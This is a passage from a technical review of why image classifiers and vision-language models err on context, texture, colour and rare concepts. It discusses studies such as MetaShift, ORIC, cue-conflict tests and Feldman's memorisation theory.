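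Singh and colleagues also found the gap in animal attributes, such as "white" or "long legs". *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), an attempt to reproduce their results, largely confirms this. For "white", which usually appears with "ground", the original scores were 24.8 without "ground" and 85.8 with it, and the reproduction got 27.5 and 86.3. The remedy's gains on these attributes were not reproduced as well. The two largest, for "tree" and "long legs", became small losses.

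### Dogs next to shelves

The effect of an unfamiliar accompanying object depends on what the network has learned about the alternatives. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sorted the labelled photographs in the Visual Genome collection by what else is in them, into 12,868 sets, such as cats with a sink or dogs with a frisbee, across 410 classes. They then linked sets that share photographs and used the links to calculate a distance between any two sets.

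In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs and tested them on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training photographs of cats always showed them with sofas or beds. Only the training photographs of dogs varied, and the total stayed at 400.

| Dogs in the training photographs | Distance from dogs with shelves | Test dogs labelled "dog" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| with cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4 |
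| with bags or boxes | 0.71 | 60.5 |
| with benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7 |
| with boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0 |

Guessing would get half of the dogs right, so an accuracy of 24% means that something in the pictures led the classifier to answer "cat". If all the cats in training are indoors and most of the dogs are on boats or surfboards, furniture is a good clue for "cat", and the test dogs are surrounded by furniture. Accuracy fell less for horses in barns, from 96.4% to 72.9%, and more for cups with coffee, from 88.8% to 27.6%.

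An unfamiliar object next to the animal can also be harmless. In another experiment, the network was trained without any pictures of cats with faucets or dogs with frisbees, yet it classified 98.1% and 96.6% of such pictures correctly, respectively. The faucet probably helped, because other indoor scenes in training were mostly associated with cats.

Even a few counterexamples seem to help. Liang and Zou trained networks on 1,700 pictures, mostly of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and varied the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. When that share fell from 12% to 1%, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of animal and setting fell from 71.5% to 56.2%. Several training methods designed for such problems did somewhat better at 1%, but none was consistently the best across the tests. The test set had only 576 pictures, so small differences between methods mean little.

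### An elephant in the living room

The photographs in MetaShift differ in more than which other objects appear with the subject. For example, a dog on a surfboard stands differently from a dog by a shelf. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) changed an object's surroundings while keeping its pixels the same. They cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into other photographs and moved them in small steps, running object detectors at each position.

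*The Elephant in the Room* pastes an elephant into a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to couch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues counted these side effects in 29 photographs by comparing the detector's boxes before and after the paste. By a fairly loose standard, the boxes for the original objects changed noticeably at 20.6% of positions. Most of these changes came from the pasted object covering others, and the figure fell to 4.5% when they kept only positions where it covered nothing. They don't report how often the detector missed the pasted object itself, so the elephant shows only that this can happen.

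Unlikely combinations of objects may not explain all of the errors. A pasted object has sharp edges that don't occur in ordinary photographs. Detectors also delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so a change in one box can affect its neighbours. The detector still made mistakes when the pasted object came from the same photograph. In one picture, it labelled a copied cow's foot "remote" when the foot was near a television. The foot presumably looked a little like a remote control, and the television may have made the detector more likely to choose that label.

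Rosenfeld and colleagues altered parts of one picture to find out why a detector had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Background pixels inside and outside the box therefore affected the label, at least for this picture. Lau and colleagues moved objects to new backgrounds and found that detectors' confidence changed little on average, so such large effects may be exceptions.

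### People use context too

Using context is not a mistake in itself. Singh and colleagues write that context helps people recognise objects, citing a 1982 study by Irving Biederman and colleagues of scenes in which objects break the usual relations with their surroundings. They add that context helps most when the object is ambiguous or partly hidden. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. A 2008 study by Olivier Joubert and colleagues also found that an unexpected setting interferes with rapid recognition.

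Probability theory says that a good observer should use context. Let $o$ be the pixels of a possible train and $s$ the rest of the scene. If the look of the train itself doesn't depend on the scene, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{train}\mid o,s)}{P(\text{no train}\mid o,s)} = \frac{P(o\mid\text{train})}{P(o\mid\text{no train})}\times\frac{P(\text{train}\mid s)}{P(\text{no train}\mid s)}$$

Suppose the odds of a train in an office are 1 to 1,000. A blurred shape that is ten times as likely to appear when there is a train as when there isn't raises the odds only to 1 to 100, so "no train" is the right answer. A clear view that is 100,000 times as likely to appear when there is a train makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour, and the office should no longer change the answer.

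A classifier may extract too little evidence from a clearly visible object, as when it misses a microwave on a lawn. It may also have learned the wrong odds from training photographs in which every feeder comes with a hummingbird. When an object conflicts with its scene, people can keep looking, but an ordinary classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture. An odd scene can therefore make it less accurate but not slower.

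### Vision-language models and unexpected objects

More recent tests measure how well vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about pictures, detect whether an object is present. A model can make two errors on this task: reporting an absent object or missing a present one.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, began with 50 ordinary questions from an older test, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. They kept the pictures but changed the questions to ask about less expected objects that were present, or more plausible ones that were absent. For example, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle in the same picture. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones. Random answers would score about 50. Visual difficulty may have contributed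 to the drop, because a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller or harder to see than the bat. Li, Ling and colleagues rule this out because the pictures are identical, but the objects in the questions differ.

The full test has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. GPT-5 used a list of the larger objects in each photograph, without the image itself, to classify each smaller object as likely or unlikely to be there. The questions use the unlikely ones as unexpected objects. A CLIP model selected absent objects that fitted the scene. In a sample of 300 questions, people found problems with 2%.

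The August 2025 version of GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and reported 11% of the absent ones as present. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that accepts any object name as a query, missed 8% but reported 45% of the absent ones as present.

The unexpected objects come from the smaller things in each picture, so Li, Ling and colleagues compared objects of similar size in the two tests. The table shows how often GPT-5 found an object that was present.

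| Object size | Older test (%) | Unexpected objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Medium | 88.5 | 71.7 |
| Large | 94.3 | 84.3 |

At each size, GPT-5 found 10 to 17 percentage points fewer of the unexpected objects than of the expected ones, so their small size can't explain the whole drop. Size mattered about as much as expectation, since the gap between small and large objects was 16 points in both tests. The unexpected objects may also be more hidden or look more unusual, and the comparison doesn't control for either.

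False reports also occur outside tests built from COCO. *DASH* (2025) describes an automatic search of ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web pictures, for groups of similar images in which a model reports the same absent object. Such errors were widespread, although many researchers had considered the problem solved.

Li, Ling and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on 600 questions of the new type, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8% on absent objects, but only from 74.6% to 75.9% on unexpected objects that were present. The training mostly taught the model to stop reporting things that weren't there.

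## Texture, colour and local pattern

Besides backgrounds and companion objects, an object's own surface can mislead a classifier, and so can any patch of the picture whose fine pattern or colour resembles another class. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected this when they saw how classifiers mislabelled dragonflies. Other researchers have since argued that texture bias, a tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than outline, explains classifiers' failures across ImageNet-A as a whole.

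### Why small patches can be enough

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested how well a classifier can do without seeing whole objects. They built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each position in the final feature map depends on a patch of the image at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores the patches separately and combines the scores, so it can't use how the patches are arranged.

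BagNets do surprisingly well on ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports their top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones. With 9-pixel patches, each covering about a six-hundredth of the picture, it is 70.0%. It rises to 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Five random guesses would be right 0.5% of the time.

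Weak evidence from many patches can add up to a confident answer. Suppose each of 50 patches favours the right class over a rival by odds of only 1.1 to 1. If the patches were independent, together they would favour it by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117 to 1. Neighbouring patches of fur are far from independent, so the combined odds are lower. Weak evidence can also add up to a wrong class, as when patches of pasture favour "cow" in a photograph of something else.

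Leon Gatys and colleagues had earlier found that a classifier can also do without positions. They summarised a network's features with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features occurs together over the $N$ positions of a layer:

$$G_{kl} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{ik} f_{il}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix contains no information about where anything is. Geirhos and colleagues report that a simple classifier using such matrices was almost as accurate as the original network.

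These results show that local pattern is enough to classify most ImageNet images, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50, which can use outlines, ignores them.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

To find out whether ordinary networks follow outline or surface, Geirhos and colleagues made images with the outline of one class and the surface of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, chair and truck, and kept only those that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then combined the objects and textures by style transfer, which repaints one picture to match the Gram matrices of another. This produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

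People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that no answer was right or wrong. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the outline and $n_t$ the number that match the surface, the score is

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| | Answers matching the outline (%) | Answers matching the surface (%) |
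|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The gap between people and networks is very large, but the score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when convolutional networks could choose only among the test's categories, they named the outline's category for 20% of the images and the surface's for 30%. About half of their answers matched neither. When the networks could choose from all their labels, the figures fell to 4% and 21%.

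Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues in a sample of the images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for outlines but only 0.29 for surfaces, so people often couldn't tell which object a surface came from. This may partly explain why people preferred shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections. The repainted surfaces also carry colour and small pieces of outline. They cover the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions gets more evidence for the surface's category than for the outline's. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

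Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images that show one cue at a time. People recognise ten of its 20 categories, such as hourglass, by shape and the other ten, such as strawberry, by texture. The score for each image is one divided by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct label ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total score is 0.49 on this set, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Because the new images never set shape against texture, they test only how well a network uses each cue alone. A network could use both equally well and still rely more on texture when the two conflict.

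### Assigning a texture to a photograph

Cat outlines filled with elephant skin don't occur in ordinary photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the effect of texture in ImageNet-A itself. They had noticed that photographs with the same wrong label often share a pattern, for example those that ResNet-50 labels "honeycomb". (That answer can't occur under the set's usual scoring, which leaves out honeycomb, so they evidently counted all 1,000 outputs.)

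ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of 362,880 computer-generated pictures of textures, about 7%, with over 96% confidence, so a pattern alone can produce a confident label. The pictures covered 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, grid and waffled. Many of the labels made sense, such as "window screen" for grids and "waffle iron" for waffled surfaces.

Their Texture Association Value measures how closely texture $i$ goes with object class $j$. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of pictures of texture $i$ that the network labels $j$, then

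$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1-TH_i)\;PO_{ij}\,(1-OH_j)$$

$$PT_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_{j}N_{ij}},\qquad PO_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_{i}N_{ij}}$$

$$TH_i=-\sum_j PT_{ij}\log PT_{ij},\qquad OH_j=-\sum_i PO_{ij}\log PO_{ij}$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of pictures with the texture that get the label, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of pictures with the label that have the texture. $TH_i$ is the entropy of the texture's labels, which is zero if the labels are all the same and grows as they spread out. $OH_j$ is the entropy of the textures that receive the label. The value is high only if the texture mostly gets one label and that label mostly goes to one texture.

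Take two textures with 100 pictures each and a network with two labels.

| Texture | Labelled "zebra" | Labelled "shower curtain" |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 90 | 10 |
| Dotted | 30 | 70 |

For striped and "zebra", $PT$ is 0.9 and $PO$ is 90/120, or 0.75. With logarithms to base 2, $TH$ is 0.47 and $OH$ is 0.81. The value is $0.9\times0.53\times0.75\times0.19$, or about 0.068. It is 0.003 for striped and "shower curtain", 0.002 for dotted and "zebra", and 0.033 for dotted and "shower curtain". (With 1,000 labels an entropy can exceed 1 and turn its factor negative, so the formula makes sense only if the entropies are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

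To assign a texture to a photograph $x$, Hoak and colleagues compare the network's confidences $p(x)$ with each texture's row of values and pick the texture whose row points in the most similar direction:

$$\mathrm{TID}(x)=\arg\max_i \frac{p(x)\cdot \mathrm{TAV}_i}{\lVert p(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{TAV}_i\rVert}$$

Suppose that, for a photograph of a zebra, the network outputs 20% "zebra" and 80% "shower curtain". The similarity is 0.29 for "striped" and 0.98 for "dotted", so the method labels the texture "dotted" even if the photograph shows only stripes.

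### How much of the agreement is built in

Hoak and colleagues found each class's usual texture by applying this method to the ImageNet validation photographs and taking the most frequent result. They then assigned textures to the ImageNet-A photographs. More than 90% got a texture other than the usual one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture was usual for the predicted class but not for the true class. They conclude that natural adversarial photographs "are a consequence of texture bias".

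The zebra example shows the trouble with this inference. The method never examines the pixels for a pattern, only the network's confidences. If nearly all the confidence goes to one class $j$, the similarity to texture $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{TAV}_{ij}}{\lVert \mathrm{TAV}_i\rVert}$$

which depends on the predicted class and on nothing else about the photograph. Every picture that the network confidently calls "honeycomb" then gets the same texture, whether or not it contains anything like a honeycomb. Agreement with the prediction is partly built in. It isn't complete, because many ImageNet-A predictions spread their confidence over several classes.

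Disagreement with the true class is also partly built into the experiment. ResNet-50 gets 0.00% of ImageNet-A right here, so every prediction is wrong. There are 56 textures for 1,000 classes, and if they were spread evenly, two unrelated classes would share a texture less than 2% of the time. Errors between unrelated classes should therefore show a high rate of disagreement, whatever caused them. The same figure for ordinary ImageNet errors would be a useful comparison.

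Hoak and colleagues checked their method against people. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for each photograph, one from the method and three at random. They agreed with the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but 13% for "cobwebbed". For some photographs of coiled snakes, people chose "swirly" and the method chose "flecked".

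The check used ImageNet validation photographs, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. When the network recognises a dog, its confidences resemble those it gives to pictures of fur, and a person looking at the dog will also choose "hairy". The check therefore provides little evidence about photographs that the network gets wrong. Asking people to name the textures in ImageNet-A, without showing them the network's answers, would test the claim directly.

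Even a correct texture label wouldn't show where in the picture the pattern is. Hoak and colleagues point out that people may name the texture of the central object while the method responds to patterns across the whole picture. A misclassified stingray on gravel could therefore count as a texture error even though the gravel is the background. Cropping to the object corrects many ImageNet-A answers without changing the object's surface, so some of the errors Hoak and colleagues attribute to texture probably come from the surroundings.

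### Training on restyled photographs

A better test is to reduce a network's texture bias and count its errors again, because the measurement then doesn't depend on the network's own representation of texture. Geirhos and colleagues made the training set for this by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This leaves the outlines mostly intact but makes the surfaces useless for identifying objects.

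Local pattern is not enough to classify the images in Stylized-ImageNet. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on them, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50. Training the ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 22% to 81%, close to the human figure in many categories. However, its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both collections and then further on ordinary ImageNet brought that accuracy back to 76.72%.

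Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with style transfer raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points over the baseline of 2.17%, or about ten more photographs out of 7,500. Several training changes that don't target texture helped more. If texture bias were the main cause of these errors, style transfer would probably have helped much more.

The result doesn't completely rule out texture as a cause. Many ImageNet-A photographs are hard for more than one reason, and a network that stops relying on texture will still miss an animal that is tiny or half hidden. How the bias is reduced may matter too. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2021), Yingwei Li and colleagues trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues to teach them to use both, which improved accuracy on ImageNet-A.

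Comparisons of existing networks do not support the texture explanation either. AlexNet has a shape share of 42.9% and VGG-16 has 17.2%, yet VGG-16 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet-A, at 2.63% against 1.77% in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. But the two networks differ in many other ways, and the filter used to build ImageNet-A pushed both scores close to zero.

### Removing one cue at a time

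Burgert and colleagues think the cue-conflict test doesn't show which cues a network depends on in ordinary photographs. A network may classify by texture when texture and shape conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

The researchers used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to remove global shape, then did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to remove local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

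| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

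The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when a filter weakened the texture in images, but only 28% when small image tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

The tile sizes help reconcile this result with the earlier findings. Tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 by 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 by 6 grid. The network hardly relies on how the larger tiles are arranged, but it does rely on patterns that the smaller tiles cut apart, perhaps the size of a head or a wheel. It therefore uses patterns larger than the finest detail but much smaller than the whole outline.

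The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere, so they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues define it as fine, repetitive surface detail, and they count the outline of a part as shape. A network that labels an image "bottle" because it detects small bottle outlines has a texture bias under the first definition but relies on local shape under the second. Both groups agree that the basic ResNet-50 makes little use of an object's overall shape.

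Training matters, since the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% of its accuracy after modern training, up from 28%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already traced texture bias largely to training data and augmentation, the random changes made to training photographs. Later accounts of that work disagree about cropping. Hoak and colleagues cite it as finding that random crops increase texture bias, while Burgert and colleagues list cropping among the techniques that increase shape bias. Hoak and colleagues' version is more plausible, because a random crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves part of its surface.

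Burgert and colleagues chose their photographs mainly from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so most were unusually easy. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on average only 62% of accuracy remained after the texture filter was applied, and 24% after small tiles were shuffled. The order of the cues stayed the same in 88% of classes. Stingrays and American alligators, which are both in ImageNet-A, were among the exceptions that depended heavily on texture.

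### Matching the damage

Shuffling an image's tiles and smoothing its surfaces may do different amounts of damage, regardless of which cue the network uses. Shuffling also adds artificial edges and mixes pieces of the object with the background. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare shape and texture at equal damage in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

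They weakened texture with a blur and shape with a smooth warp that bends the picture, each at many strengths. To measure the damage, they computed simple features of each picture without a neural network and found the directions in which the 16 categories differ most. $J$ is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage is the share of this separation that the alteration removes:

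$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues found that, at equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. They take this as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

The blur makes that conclusion less secure. Burgert and colleagues measured how well edges survive smoothing, on a scale where the original picture scores 1. Their bilateral filter scored 0.80, but the type of blur Jiang and colleagues used scored 0.66. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from blurred local shape. A warp, by contrast, keeps neighbouring parts joined, so it may leave much of the local shape usable. The damage measure doesn't settle this, because it tracks how well categories separate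 on one set of hand-designed features, which may not be the ones a network uses. Jiang and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee a clean separation of the two cues.

Both experiments remove useful evidence from photographs that networks usually classify correctly, so neither measures what goes wrong in ImageNet-A. An ImageNet-A photograph may instead contain a pattern that counts as evidence for a wrong class. A network that loses little accuracy when texture is removed from ordinary photographs could still be misled by such a pattern. In this respect, ImageNet-A photographs are closer to the cue-conflict images, although a misleading pattern rarely covers the whole photograph as it does in those images.

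### Colour

Colour seems to matter less than shape or texture on ordinary photographs. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale. Jiang and colleagues measured 88% for their ResNet-50, and greyscale harmed each of the ten networks they tested less than blurring or warping did. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left and lost nearly all their accuracy with only colour left.

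These averages hide large differences between classes and kinds of picture. Sunglasses, coffeepots and ladles were among the ImageNet classes that depended most on colour. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images depended much more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. The cues a network relies on thus depend on which ones are useful in its training data.

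Colour can also determine a classifier's answer for a single photograph. One classifier labelled a photograph "banana" until Hendrycks and colleagues recoloured it. A greyscale test on easy photographs would miss such cases because colour usually supports the right class in those photographs. Converting all of ImageNet-A to greyscale and counting the answers that change from wrong to right would give a rough estimate of how often colour misleads, but the test would need a network that was not used to filter the dataset.

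## Objects and settings that are rare in the training data

A classifier can fail on a photograph because it learned from too few photographs of that kind, even when nothing in the photograph is misleading. Pastures and feeders, by contrast, mislead a classifier because they appear mainly with one class in its training photographs.

### Three kinds of rarity

Some classes are rare. Web captions seldom mention the night snake, so a model that learns from captions has few examples of it. Common classes also have rare appearances, such as a fox seen from an odd angle or a toy ambulance. Familiar objects can also appear in rare settings. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa. Photographs of cheetahs and of snow are common, but few show both.

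The picture of a cheetah in snow combines a rare setting with a misleading cue. Snow raises the classifier's score for "snow leopard", and this effect would be weaker if more of the training photographs showed other big cats in snow.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the errors on ImageNet-A to "the long tail of scene configurations", which covers rare appearances and rare settings. Rare classes matter little, because ImageNet has at least 732 training photographs for every class, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes such as snow leopard for being rare. But even a large class can have very few pictures of rare appearances or settings. If toys and drawings are as scarce in the training photographs as Volkov and colleagues found them in the validation set, a class of 1,300 has about 17 toys and drawings of all kinds.

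### Why a classifier has to memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyzes mathematically how rare examples affect a learner's accuracy. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups, such as birds in close-up, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. A few subgroups are common and very many are rare. He assumes that a learner can't do well on some subgroups until it has seen at least one example of each.

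In a training set of $n$ examples, some subgroups will appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of all photographs, learning the label of its one example will probably help the classifier label other members later. If the example is an outlier or has the wrong label, learning it doesn't help. The classifier can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so to keep its error low it has to learn the labels of all such examples, including the unhelpful ones.

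Feldman calls this memorisation and defines it by what happens when one example is missing. Let $h$ be the classifier that training produces. The memorisation of example $i$, a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = q_i^{\text{in}} - q_i^{\text{out}}$$

where $q_i^{\text{in}}$ is the probability that $h(x_i)=y_i$ after training on the whole set, and $q_i^{\text{out}}$ is the same probability after training without example $i$.

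The value is near 0 for a typical photograph, which the classifier would get right after training only on the others. It is near 1 for a photograph that the classifier gets right only when that photograph was in its training set.

Feldman also calculates the price of not memorising. In the simplest version of his model, a learner's expected error is at least

$$\mathrm{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m_1],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

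where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error any learner could reach, $m_1$ is the number of one-of-a-kind training examples that the learner gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subgroup. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subgroups that did.

"Does Learning Require Memorization?" includes a calculation with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, where each subgroup's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only member of their subgroup, and the expected frequency of such a subgroup, $\tau_1$, is about $0.47/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that only guesses the labels of those examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds $0.17\times0.9\times0.47$, or about 7 percentage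 points, to its error.

In this example, even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because roughly 17% of new photographs belong to subgroups missing from the training set, and guessing gets 90% of those wrong. These photographs cause about twice as much error as a failure to memorise would add.

The model is stricter than real learning, since a network that has seen many upside-down dogs may cope somewhat better with an upside-down fox. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare features can also help with new combinations of those features.

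### What one training photograph changes

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. Any given photograph was in the training set of about 1,400 of them and missing from the other 600. Comparing the two groups on that photograph gives its memorisation, and comparing them on a test picture $x'_j$ with label $y'_j$ gives its influence on that picture:

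$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=\Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\text{ in training}]-\Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\text{ left out}]$$

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. When Feldman and Zhang removed that 32% and trained again, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. So the highly memorised photographs contributed more to accuracy than average ones, even though some were mislabelled.

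ImageNet had 1,641 pairs of photographs from the same class in which a memorised training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, or 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of those photographs only one training photograph had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two photographs look very similar to a person.

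Some of the pairs of training and test pictures are artefacts. When the influence is above 0.4, the two pictures are almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs, but more than 80% of the influences are below that. The method also misses anything the model learns from a few photographs together. If three training pictures show a dog in the same odd pose, leaving out one of them changes little. ImageNet's test pictures came from the same searches as its training pictures, so they are more likely than iNaturalist photographs to have a close match in the training set.

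Feldman and Zhang tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures in 100 classes, by removing every training picture that belonged to a high-influence pair and retraining. Accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.54-point drop on the whole test set.

A further experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests that networks memorise rare examples mostly in the layers before the last one. Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained ResNet-50 fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 training pictures then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features already placed the odd pictures close to others of their class.

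### Counting concepts in web data

ImageNet's labels make it easy to count the images in each class. CLIP learns from web pictures with free-form captions, so researchers have to estimate how often a concept such as a goldfish appears in its training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 4,029 concepts taken from the class names, captions and prompts of 27 test sets.

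The researchers counted a training example towards one of 4,029 concepts only if both its caption and its picture matched that concept. To match captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by the nouns they contain. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contain all of them. To match pictures, they used RAM++, an automatic tagger that marks which of the concepts a picture shows. They required both matches because the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the examples, depending on the collection.

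More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the five collections, which range from 3 million to 400 million examples. Udandarao and colleagues then plotted the accuracy of CLIP models against concept frequency, averaged over 17 classification test sets. With frequency $f$ on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) \approx a + b\log_{10} f$$

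Each tenfold increase in the number of examples goes with a gain of $b$ points. Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 10 and a concept with 1,000 examples gets 40%.

| Examples of the concept | Accuracy (%) | Extra examples for the last 10 points | Gain per 1,000 extra examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | | |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,000 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 90,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 900,000 | 0.01 |

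If adding data moved each concept along this line, collecting ten times as many images of every concept would raise accuracy on rare and common concepts by the same 10 points, without narrowing the gap between them.

Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend in a model trained without the 50 million examples most similar to the test pictures, although its accuracy was much lower. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated examples with a different mix of concepts. On a new test set of 290 very rare concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, with smaller drops for the larger models.

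Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions, but matched words to concepts more carefully. They used one language model to list synonyms for each concept, so that "running shoes" would count as sneakers, and another to discard captions in which "tiger" meant a shark or a golfer. Concepts with higher counts also tended to be recognised more accurately. CLIP models correctly classify 60–80% of ImageNet pictures overall, but less than 10% of the pictures in each of more than ten classes, including the night snake.

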